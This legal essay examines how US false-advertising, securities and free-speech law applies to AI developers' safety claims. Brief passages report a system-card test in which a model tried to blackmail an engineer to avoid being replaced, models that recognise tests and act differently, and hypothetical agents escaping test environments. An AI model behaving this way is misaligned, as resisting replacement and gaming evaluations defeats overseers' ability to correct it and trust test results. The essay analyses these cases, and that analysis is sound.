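In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 men. Shareholders said the company had deliberately misled them about its safety record, and federal judge Irene Berger refused to dismiss their suit (Insurance Journal, *Judge Won’t Dismiss Massey Shareholder Suit Over Safety*, 2012).

The shareholders' best evidence was the rate at which injuries kept Massey's miners off work. Massey reported this rate regularly and told investors that the 2009 figure, 1.67, was the best in its history. After the explosion, it corrected the figure to 2.33. Former miners testified that the company had discouraged injured workers from filing paperwork that would have raised the rate. Berger found that investors would probably have cared about the rate, since Massey itself had presented it as the measure of its success.

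She also let the shareholders sue over much vaguer statements, including that safety was "job one every day" and that Massey was a "recognized industry leader in safety", even though Ford had won its case over almost the same boast. Berger reasoned that a court could test Massey's claims against its record, which allegedly included the worst fatality rate in the country at its large mines. Her other reason was that the company had repeatedly linked safety to productivity and profit. Massey replied that a government website listed its violations, but she would not assume that investors could have worked out the truth from it. The website also could not have shown them that guards allegedly warned miners when an inspector arrived.

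Berger was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that the allegations were true. The shareholders never had to prove them at trial, because the case settled for $265 million, according to Robbins Geller, a law firm that represents investors.

BP's investors brought similar claims over statements the company made before and after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Mondaq's *Southern District of Texas Offers Guidance as to the Types of Representations* explains that Judge Keith Ellison held in 2012 that "vague, optimistic statements" without specific facts could not support a claim. But he let investors pursue claims over twelve statements about BP's progress on the recommendations of an independent safety panel, its ability to contain a spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and the rate at which oil was escaping.

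The investors then added claims about BP's main safety system. Ellison (2013), in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*, quotes the chief executive's statement that the system governed "every BP project, site, operation and facility". According to the investors, it covered only the rigs BP owned, and contractors owned the rigs at six of the seven wells BP was working on in the Gulf in early 2010. The word "every" makes the statement a claim that a court can check, rather than just a reassuring description. A developer would face the same kind of accusation if it wrote that its framework governed every model but did not apply it to experimental models used only internally.

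An ethics code can also contain checkable claims. Signet Jewelers' code stated that the company made employment decisions solely on merit, but investors alleged widespread sexual harassment. A&O Shearman's *Southern District of New York Denies Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* reports that Signet asked for judgment in its favour after the Cigna ruling and lost. Judge Colleen McMahon held that the Cigna ruling had not changed the law on materiality, according to Pomerantz's *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud*. Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen report that Signet later settled for $240 million.

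### Puffery in consumer cases and recent AI rulings

Consumers tend to have less expertise than investors, and courts have sometimes interpreted safety claims made to consumers quite literally. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), the ball of a golf-training device hit a 13-year-old boy on the head while he was using it. The packaging had promised "Completely safe ball will not hit player", which the California Supreme Court treated as a statement of fact, not puffery. In a 2003 case about satellite television, a California appeals court made the usual distinction, holding that "crystal clear" pictures were puffery but that a customer could sue over the number of channels.

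Few developers would call a frontier model "completely safe". "Safe" without "completely" is harder to classify because its meaning depends on the surrounding words. "Safe, responsible AI for everyone" is a slogan, but a parent can read "Safe for use by children under 13" as a definite claim about who can use the product.

Two recent decisions on AI have followed the same distinction, though neither concerned catastrophic risk. In January 2025 a federal judge in New York let investors pursue claims that GigaCloud, an online marketplace for furniture and other bulky goods, had overstated its use of AI. Whether a company uses AI is a fact, even if the surrounding language is promotional. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", because the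 cars still needed an attentive driver. A product name alone can therefore mislead people about safety.

### Opinions and the Omnicare test

The leading case on opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing home residents, had told investors in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought its shares then sued.

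The court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A chief executive who says "our televisions have the highest resolution on the market" has made a false statement if a rival released a better one last month. If she says "I believe" they do, and she does believe it, the statement is true. But an opinion can still create liability in three situations:

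- The speaker does not hold it. "I believe" is itself a factual claim about the speaker's mind.
- It contains a false fact. If the executive adds "because we use a patented technology", there must be such a technology.
- It omits facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect to know. "We believe our conduct is lawful" can mislead if the company never asked a lawyer, or if its lawyers disagreed.

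The court limited claims based on omitted facts. A company does not have to mention every piece of contrary evidence. For example, if six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts it, leaving out the doubt does not make the company's opinion misleading. Readers must also consider nearby warnings and industry custom. Investors who sue must identify particular facts about what the company knew or did, and cannot rely only on its failure to explain its reasoning.

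Suppose a developer writes, "We judge the risk of a serious cyberattack to be low." A later attack involving the model would not make that sentence false. An investigator would have to check the company's records from before publication to see whether it held that opinion. An email in which the executive who approved the sentence called the risk "frighteningly high" would suggest that the opinion was insincere. It is harder to say what the company believed if its security team thought the risk was high and its board thought it was low.

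More often, the problem would be the basis for the opinion. Readers of a system card expect such a judgment to follow tests, so it would mislead them if the company had run none, had tested only an earlier and weaker version, or knew that most of its own evaluators had rejected the conclusion. One dissenter out of seven would probably not be enough to make it misleading, although a dissenter who had found a working attack would matter more than one who was merely uneasy. If the company had instead written that the risk was "below one in 10,000", readers would expect much more work behind the figure. The U.S. Supreme Court made this point by comparing an executive's estimate that her warehouse holds 1.3 million televisions with a statement that it holds "enough" of them.

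*Omnicare* applies directly to the registration statement that Anthropic has filed to sell its shares. Its reasoning extends beyond registration statements because the court drew on the ordinary law of misrepresentation, under which an opinion carries more weight when the speaker has information that the listener can't get. The court cited an 1884 English case in which the seller of a hotel had described its occupant as "a most desirable tenant" when he was behind on the rent. Frontier developers have a similar advantage over their readers, who rarely see the test results. The FTC takes nearly the same approach to statements made to consumers. Under its 1983 policy statement, an opinion can be deceptive if it is not honestly held, if it misrepresents its basis, or if people reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

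### Promises and forecasts

California's definition of deceit includes "a promise, made without any intention of performing it". In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), a man alleged that an employer had persuaded him to move his family from New York to Los Angeles by promising a secure job that it did not expect to last. The California Supreme Court let him sue for fraud.

Breaking a promise does not prove that it was a lie. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), the same court required more than non-performance to show what the promisor originally intended. If a developer promised in January to pause at a certain threshold and released the model anyway in June, the state would need something like board minutes from before January recording a decision never to pause. If the board made that decision only in March, repeating the promise in April could still be fraud.

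Consumer law is stricter. The FTC did not have to show that Gateway Learning already planned to rent out customers' information when the company promised not to.

Securities law gives forecasts special protection. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour for "forward-looking statements", such as predictions of earnings or plans for new products. A company is generally protected if it identifies the statement as a forecast and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

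Investors sued Peabody Energy after a fire at one of its coal mines in Australia. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action*, the judge allowed claims over statements about the fire itself but not over Peabody's general praise of its safety. He also protected the company's estimates of when the mine might reopen, which were forecasts or opinions based on incomplete information.

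This safe harbour applies only to private suits under the federal securities laws. A developer can't use it when a customer or a state attorney general sues over a safety claim, or in cases under the UCL, the FTC Act or the state frontier AI laws. Even in securities suits, it excludes initial public offerings, where a developer might most want it.

The safe harbour also does not protect a false statement about the present worded as a warning about the future. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue over that warning. A developer that writes "our agents could escape their test environment" after several have escaped would have the same problem.

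### How the defences fit the state frontier AI laws

The puffery doctrine should apply almost unchanged to SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts, because they forbid only materially false or misleading statements, and a phrase nobody would rely on is not material. The audience could make some difference, since a safety official might read "extensively red-teamed" as a claim that specialists had spent weeks attacking the model, while a casual user would read it only as praise.

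The opinion defence is more complicated because *Omnicare* interpreted a statute that expressly covers omissions, and none of the three state laws now does. A developer could therefore argue that it may lawfully leave out the basis of an opinion. The better answer is that the state laws ban misleading statements, which include half-truths. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors could sue over half-truths but not pure silence under a different securities rule.

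The *Omnicare* test also overlaps with the good-faith exception in the state laws, since both depend on sincerity and a reasonable basis. A developer does not need the exception for an honest opinion with a reasonable basis, because that opinion is not misleading, and an insincere or baseless opinion would not qualify for it. The exception therefore matters most for honest mistakes of fact, such as a miscopied test score.

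How the law treats a broken promise depends on where the company made it. A large developer has a duty to follow its framework, so if it breaks a promise made there, its original intention does not matter. If its chief executive makes the same promise only on a podcast, that duty does not apply. The state would have to show that the promise was misleading when he made it, and he could answer that he sincerely and reasonably expected to keep it.

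### Four published sentences

Developers published the four sentences below in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Suppose that each company repeated its sentence today about a current model, and that SB 53 applied.

xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) said that the company "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". This is puffery, because "considers" does not commit the company to any result, and a state would fail if it argued that xAI should have considered safety more seriously. The framework also set a standard that is much more useful to an enforcer. Before release, xAI's models were to answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted queries. If the company claimed to have met that standard when its own tests showed that the models answered one in ten, it would have made a false statement of fact.

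In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described worrying behaviour in tests, then wrote, "we don't believe that these concerns constitute a major new risk." This is an opinion, and the company gave reasons for it, including that the model was poor at pursuing harmful aims on its own. It also disclosed much of the evidence against its conclusion, such as a test scenario in which the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. A reader could weigh that evidence and disagree. To show that the sentence was misleading, the state would need to find something important that Anthropic left out, such as a test in which the model carried out a long and competent act of sabotage.

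In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This is a claim about what evidence the company held, so its files could prove the claim false, even though it sounds like an opinion about risk. Because of the word "definitive", the sentence would be literally true but probably misleading if OpenAI had strong but inconclusive results from a trial with novices and did not mention them. OpenAI could still argue that the omission was not material. It announced in the same passage that it would treat the model as highly capable in biology and apply the corresponding safeguards, so a reader who knew about the trial might not have acted differently.

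OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deployed a model that had reached "High" capability. This is a promise, so a fraud claim would require proof that OpenAI did not intend to keep it. Under SB 53, the state could instead try to prove that OpenAI deployed a model without such safeguards. However, the word "sufficiently" leaves the standard largely to OpenAI's judgment. A court would be reluctant to override that judgment, but it could decide whether anyone at OpenAI had made it before release. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and undertook to acknowledge any such change publicly. If it relaxed a requirement for that reason and told nobody, the state could prove a breach without having to establish how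 much safety was sufficient.

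## What evidence must a developer have before it claims a model is safe?

Under US advertising law, anyone who makes an objective claim about a product must already have a reasonable basis for it. Under this rule, called the substantiation doctrine, a developer without such a basis can be liable for a safety claim even if the claim turns out to be true. The rule could matter a great deal for frontier models because nobody can yet show conclusively whether most of them are safe. An enforcer may find it easier to prove that a developer lacked evidence than that its claim was false.

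### The Pfizer rule

The reasonable basis doctrine comes from an FTC case against Pfizer. The company had advertised that one of its products anaesthetised the nerves in sunburned skin, and the FTC objected that it needed support for this claim before making it, as the law firm Davis+Gilbert explains. In its 1972 decision, the agency reasoned that a consumer "should not be compelled to enter into an economic gamble" on whether a product works, according to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021). The FTC dismissed the case but kept the rule that advertisers need support before they make a claim. A law-review note, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, quotes the agency's warning that an unsupported claim was unlawful "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true".

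Under the FTC's 1984 policy statement, an objective claim implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. If the advertiser has none, that implication is false, even if the claim is true. An advertiser that mentions evidence, with words such as "tests prove", must have at least that evidence. If it mentions none, the FTC decides how much is enough by weighing six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable.

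Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. A false claim could be catastrophic, so there is good reason to demand a lot of evidence. The case for demanding less is that a laboratory trial with novices is slow and expensive, though cost is a weak excuse for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

For health and safety claims, the FTC usually requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". This means tests or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The company must consider all the relevant evidence, so it can't rely on a favourable study and ignore unfavourable ones. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court agreed that a pomegranate juice company needed at least one randomised clinical trial before claiming that its products treated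 or prevented disease, but rejected a blanket requirement of two trials.

A developer must have the evidence before it makes the claim. The FTC's guidance *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies* (2024) warned companies that "Testing after the fact isn't enough." A developer that advertises a safeguard on Monday and finishes testing it on Friday has broken the rule even if the results are good. The agency may still consider Friday's results when it decides whether to sue or how broad an order to seek, so this developer would probably face no case.

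Private plaintiffs in California cannot win a false advertising case just by showing that the advertiser has no evidence for its claim. State law lets the Attorney General and certain other officials demand the evidence behind an advertiser's factual claims. But in *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio* (2003), an appeals court held that a private plaintiff must prove that the claim is false or misleading. A customer who suspects that a developer never tested its safeguards would therefore have to prove that the safeguards fail or that the tests never happened.

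### The Green Guides

The FTC's most detailed advice on vague claims about a product's merits is in its *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), usually called the Green Guides. The guides do not bind courts, and the FTC must still prove deception in each case. They cover sales to businesses as well as to consumers, so the same approach would suit a developer selling model access to a bank.

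The FTC's Green Guides advise companies not to call a product "eco-friendly" without qualification. Consumers could think the product has far-reaching benefits, or even that it does no environmental harm, and a company is very unlikely to have evidence for every reasonable meaning. "Safe AI" has the same problem. One buyer might understand it to mean that the model rarely gives bad medical advice, and another that criminals can't use it to write malware. If a developer called the phrase puffery, an enforcer could follow the FTC's approach to "eco-friendly" and argue that a vague word can convey several specific claims.

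A company can fix an overly broad claim by narrowing it. "Eco-friendly: made with recycled materials" is acceptable if the explanation is prominent and true, and if using recycled materials makes the product better for the environment overall. A narrower claim can still mislead. The guides give the example of a rug advertised as having "50% more recycled content" after its maker raised the share from 2% to 3%. A developer would mislead in the same way if it advertised "50% more attacks blocked" after raising the share of attacks its filter blocks from 2% to 3%.

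The guides also bar a company from presenting a seal it awarded itself as independent, or from using a membership logo to suggest that someone has evaluated its product. Even a certifier with a majority of outside board members is not independent if industry members can veto changes to its standards. A company with a genuine certificate must still have evidence for whatever the certificate conveys. If AI developers set up a joint body to certify their models, they would need to give up control of its standards before calling it independent.

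### Four FTC cases about AI products

The FTC has applied the doctrine to several companies that sold AI products, though none made frontier models. The FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised that its weapons scanners would detect all weapons. In October 2022, one reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The proposed order prohibited Evolv from misrepresenting its products' accuracy, false alarm rates or any test results.

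IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that it said had "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised. The FTC's order bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias unless it relies on competent and reliable testing. The company must also record the test dates, methods and results, and the number and source of the images, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

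Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, wrote in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that the meaning of "bias" was open to philosophical and political dispute. The commissioners did not have to settle it, because IntelliVision had not defined the word and so had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates across groups. A developer that calls its model "safe" without defining the word would be in the same position. On this view, a vague claim requires more evidence than a precise one, which gives developers a reason to be specific.

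DoNotPay promoted its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed like a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check the quality of its work. DoNotPay paid $193,000 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) requires the company to keep the evidence behind each claim for five years, along with any tests or complaints that contradict the claim. A similar order would prohibit a frontier developer from discarding evaluations that its model failed.

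Workado's case is the closest to the problems of testing a frontier model. The company claimed that its tool could identify AI-written text with 98% accuracy. Someone else had built the underlying model and trained it on abstracts of scholarly articles. In testing, the model correctly classified non-academic AI-generated text only about 53% of the time, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025). In its complaint, quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025), the FTC alleged that Workado had never tested the tool on the marketing copy and other plain text that its users typically submitted. The order requires the company to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim.

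All four companies settled, so no court reviewed how the FTC applied the doctrine to them. The cases were also fairly easy, since the companies either had no relevant tests or had results that contradicted their advertising. Frontier developers run many tests, and it is harder to judge what those tests can prove.

### What 300 clean tests can prove

A developer might try 300 times to get a harmful answer from its model and fail every time. It could truthfully report that result, but not conclude that the model never gives harmful answers.

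If a model gives no harmful answers in 300 test attempts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be nearly 1%. When each attempt is independent and has probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, the chance of seeing none in 300 attempts is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 1%, and lower when *p* is higher, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. The true rate could also be zero, but if it were close to 1%, a million similar attempts by users could produce up to about 10,000 harmful answers.

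A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean attempts. The table gives approximate results.

| Attempts, none harmful | 95% upper bound per attempt | Harmful answers not ruled out in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

By this measure, a test in which a model refused all 60 restricted queries would support a claim that it answers fewer than one in 20, the standard xAI set in its 2025 framework. A claim of "fewer than one in a million" would need about three million queries, all refused.

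These figures hold only if the test attempts resemble real ones. If the developer wrote 30 questions and rephrased each ten times, it learned less than it would have from 300 unrelated questions. Attackers also adapt and can reuse and share any wording that works, so the success rate after release may be far above the rate measured in tests. If the grading software missed a fifth of the harmful answers, the bound for 300 attempts rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

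The evidence would support the statement "we found no harmful answer in 300 attempts", provided the developer described the attempts and did not imply more. It would not support "our model refuses harmful requests", because most readers would take that as a claim about what happens when anyone uses the product.

### When the tested model behaves differently from the released one

A larger sample doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A company that reported the lack of egregious misalignment without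 this caveat would be overstating its evidence.

The FTC's 2016 lawsuit against Volkswagen is a precedent. The company had advertised "clean diesel" vehicles whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Volkswagen installed that software deliberately, while a language model may learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. That difference would matter in a fraud case but much less under the substantiation doctrine, because a developer that knows its model can detect tests also knows that its test results may not predict behaviour in ordinary use.

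A developer may release a model with different safeguards from those it tested. Tests run without safeguards, such as those California describes in its suit against OpenAI, provide no evidence that the safeguards work. Tests run with safeguards provide evidence only for the settings tested. On Evolv's security scanners, for example, a setting that catches more knives can also set off more alarms over laptops. Likewise, a strict filter might block nearly every question about dangerous pathogens but also refuse many biology students. A developer could not honestly advertise the strict filter's blocking rate alongside a looser filter's low rate of mistaken refusals.

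Developers also choose, and sometimes pay, the outside experts who test their models. A paid test can still count as evidence, since drug companies fund most trials of their own drugs, but the FTC expects advertisers to disclose connections that would affect how much weight people give an endorsement. Unpaid evaluators can also depend on developers. The research group METR has said that it does not charge AI companies for its evaluations, but it relies on them for early access to models. An evaluator that fears losing access may soften its criticism, and a short deadline can limit what any evaluator finds. A developer that writes "independent experts tested our model" should be able to show who chose the tests, how long the testing took and whether the developer could block publication.

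### Europe's rules on environmental claims

The European Union has gone further than the Green Guides by banning some unsupported environmental claims. Under a 2024 directive that has applied since 27 September 2026, a business may not call a product "environmentally friendly" or make a similar generic claim unless it can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance, for example under the EU Ecolabel. It may display a sustainability label only if a public authority established the label or a certification scheme with independent monitoring supports it.

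The directive also requires a company that advertises future environmental performance, such as carbon neutrality by 2035, to publish a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets and deadlines. An independent expert must regularly check the company's progress and make the findings available to consumers. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that promised to pause at a dangerous threshold would have to publish how it would measure the threshold, who would decide, and whether an outsider had confirmed that the necessary tests were taking place.

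Under this directive, a business needs evidence for its claims but does not need approval before making them. The European Commission's Green Claims proposal of March 2023 would have required an independent verifier to approve the evidence before a company published an explicit environmental claim. The Commission cited a study in which 53% of the claims examined were vague, misleading or unfounded and 40% had no supporting evidence. Progress stalled in June 2025, when the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, partly because of the burden on very small businesses.

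That burden would be a poor reason to reject advance checks on large frontier developers, which release few major models a year. A bigger difficulty is that a developer can change a model's safeguards overnight, so a certificate issued in March may no longer match the product in April. A verifier would also need an accepted method for deciding whether a model is safe.

### The objection that no agreed standard exists

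Developers can object that the doctrine requires evidence nobody has. The FTC's definition of scientific evidence requires methods that a profession generally accepts as reliable, and AI safety researchers still disagree about how to test for deception or estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Even for ordinary performance claims, the standards "are still being developed", according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025). If regulators applied the definition literally, a developer might be unable to publish even an honest estimate of catastrophic risk, and the public would know less about that risk.

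One reply is that a company that cannot support a claim can make a narrower one. The Green Guides advise marketers to name the attribute they can prove, even without scientific agreement on what makes a product "environmentally preferable". A developer can likewise report which attacks it tried, how often they worked and what it did not test, without claiming that the model is safe.

In its AI cases, the FTC objected that IntelliVision had no evidence for its claim about bias and that DoNotPay had never compared its chatbot with a lawyer. It did not need an agreed definition of bias or a general theory of legal skill to raise these objections. The FTC's orders also leave some room for new fields. DoNotPay may rely on "other evidence based on the expertise of professionals", as long as qualified people gathered and evaluated it objectively using accepted methods.

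The objection is much stronger when a developer must prove that a catastrophe is unlikely. No test can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened, and experts who see the same results may reach very different estimates. For such claims, a regulator would do better to require an honest account of the evidence and its limits than a passing test score. The objection does not excuse a developer that claims to have tested every model but has no records of the tests.

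## When does free-speech law protect statements about catastrophic risk?

A developer accused of misleading people can also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects what it said. The amendment limits the government's power to punish or compel speech. It doesn't protect false advertising, but it often protects false statements in public debate. The state frontier AI laws ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk in both settings, so the bans are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge when applied to sales claims than to essays and speeches.

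### Lies in advertising and lies in public debate

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act by six votes to three. The act made it a crime to falsely claim to have won the Medal of Honor, and federal prosecutors had charged Xavier Alvarez for doing so at a public meeting in 2007. Four of the six justices held that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. The other two thought Congress could have protected the medal with a narrower law. Both groups accepted that the government can punish perjury, fraud and lies to officials.

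Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a state may ban it outright. To restrict truthful commercial speech, a state must pass intermediate scrutiny by showing that it has a substantial interest and that the law directly serves that interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Most other laws that single out speech for its content face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the narrowest workable law. States usually lose under that test.

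Even committed free-speech groups accept that the government can act against false product claims. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) opposed the FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy but called its cases against companies such as Workado "meaningful consumer protection work". They want the agency to act only against specific falsehoods that cause concrete commercial injury. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* urges legislators to enforce existing laws on fraud and defamation before they write new ones. Under these limits, many of the statements SB 53 targets would go unpunished because such statements seldom cause commercial injury.

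### *Kasky v. Nike*

Courts find it hard to classify a company's public defence of its own conduct. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of using sweatshops in Asia. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors that the workers who made its shoes were paid fairly and protected from abuse. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco resident, sued under the UCL, claiming these statements were false. Nike replied that it was taking part in a political debate about globalisation.

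The California Supreme Court sided with Kasky in 2002, by four votes to three. It considered the speaker, the audience and the content. Nike sold shoes, was addressing customers and people who influence them, and was making factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales. The court therefore treated those claims as commercial speech, even though Nike made them in a political argument. The dissenters objected that Nike's critics could make mistakes in the same debate with far less legal risk.

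The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal, then dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, wanted to decide the case and thought Nike would probably win. Nike withheld its annual corporate responsibility report while the case was pending, and settled for $1.5 million after the dismissal.

*Kasky* still binds California's state courts, where the Attorney General sued OpenAI. Under its test, an OpenAI blog post describing how the company monitors its agents is probably commercial speech, because customers read it and the company knows the facts. A paragraph in the same post calling for national AI regulation is not commercial speech. Courts in New York and Illinois do not have to follow *Kasky*. Federal precedent gives them a looser test, based on whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular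 product and whether the speaker has an economic motive.

### One false sentence in four settings

Suppose a developer states that "no outside tester has obtained dangerous biological help from our model", when one tester has.

A false statement about catastrophic risk on a developer's sales page is commercial speech, and the First Amendment does not protect it. A state could punish the developer even for an honest mistake, so the good-faith exception in SB 53 gives developers more protection than the Constitution requires.

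The same sentence in a system card is probably commercial speech too, since it describes a product and customers read it when the product goes on sale. The developer could reply that it published the card because the law required it, not to sell anything. That is a poor reason to protect a lie, because governments have long punished false entries in required documents such as tax returns and securities filings. The developer would have a stronger argument if it challenged the duty to publish.

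A chief executive's essay on extinction risk is mostly prediction and political argument, which the First Amendment fully protects. But the sentence about the tester states a checkable fact about the company's product, and a California court could separate it from the rest, as happened with Nike's claims. Even if a court treated the whole essay as protected, the state might still be able to punish a deliberate lie. In *Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), fundraisers had told donors that much of their money would go to veterans, but kept 85 cents of every dollar. Charitable appeals are fully protected speech, yet the US Supreme Court unanimously let Illinois sue for fraud. The Court stressed that the state had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the fundraisers knew their statements were false and intended to mislead donors. SB 53 requires none of this, so the state would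 have a much weaker case over a careless error in an essay than over a deliberate lie.

Testimony to a legislature has further protection because the First Amendment guarantees the right to petition the government. Federal law already makes it a crime to lie to Congress under oath, or to knowingly deceive it in an investigation. California also protects statements in legislative proceedings from most civil claims, although its courts sometimes let a more specific statute override that privilege. A penalty for an honest but unreasonable answer to a senator would be among the hardest uses of SB 53 to defend. The confidential risk summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services have less protection, because *Alvarez* leaves states free to punish lies to officials.

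### Is "misleading" too vague when experts disagree?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and courts demand more precision when a law restricts speech. Consumer law has banned "misleading" claims for decades, but cases under it usually concern measurable facts, such as what a product contains. Serious researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from almost zero to more than half, so a prosecutor could call nearly any estimate misleading by choosing experts who disagree with it.

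In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court considered a dispute between two companies that sold rival drugs for the lungs of premature babies. One sponsored a journal article that found lower death rates with its own product, and the other sued for false advertising. The court held that a scientific conclusion on an unsettled question was not a false statement of fact, provided that it rested on genuine data that the article described accurately. By the same reasoning, a developer could publish a contested judgment that its model poses little risk, as long as it did not invent the test results behind that judgment.

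The good-faith exception reduces the vagueness problem but doesn't remove it, because it protects only reasonable statements. An executive who sincerely holds a view that most experts reject could still be held liable, even though free-speech law exists largely to protect unpopular views.

The open question of who must prove good faith also matters here. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required taxpayers to show they did not advocate overthrowing the government before they could claim a tax exemption. The Court reasoned that speakers who carry the burden of proof will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". A developer with that burden might drop an accurate warning because it could not afford to prove that the warning was reasonable.

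A court could avoid most of these problems by interpreting SB 53 narrowly. It could require the Attorney General to prove that the exception does not apply, and it could limit "misleading" to factual claims and the factual basis of opinions. Judges generally prefer an interpretation that saves a statute to one that makes it unconstitutional.

### Exaggerating the danger

The bans cover statements that overstate catastrophic risk as well as those that understate it. For example, a developer might claim that its unreleased model can design a new virus when tests showed only that it could repeat published methods. The claim could impress investors or build support for rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. It is as easy to check as a false reassurance, and easier to check than a prediction that AI will kill everyone.

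The bans are more likely to be valid because they cover both overstating and understating risk. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a government may not favour one side of a debate even when it regulates a kind of speech it could ban entirely. A law that banned only understating risk would favour one side in this way.

Enforcement could still be one-sided. An attorney general who thought warnings of extinction were marketing might pursue only the companies that issue them, while a successor might pursue only companies that reassure the public. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation made the same objection to the FTC's proposal, pointing out that a future commission could use it to police what models say about vaccines or climate science. The bans also apply only to developers, so a campaign group that exaggerates a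 model's dangers doesn't violate them. The dissenters in *Kasky* objected to the same imbalance.

### Can a state require the documents at all?

SB 53 also requires developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and the First Amendment limits compelled speech as well as censorship. The most lenient test for compelled commercial speech comes from *Zauderer* (1985), in which Ohio required a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases to mention that losing clients might owe costs. Under that test, a state can require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their own services if the rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

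In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court refused to apply that test to a California law that required anti-abortion clinics to tell patients about state-funded abortions. The Court reasoned that the notice described services the clinics did not provide and that abortion was plainly a controversial subject.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has since blocked several required disclosures. In 2023 it rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. One international agency had classified the chemical as a probable carcinogen, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and most other regulators disagreed. The court rejected even a version of the warning that mentioned the disagreement. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled hate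 speech and disinformation, because the companies would have to reveal their opinions on contested subjects.

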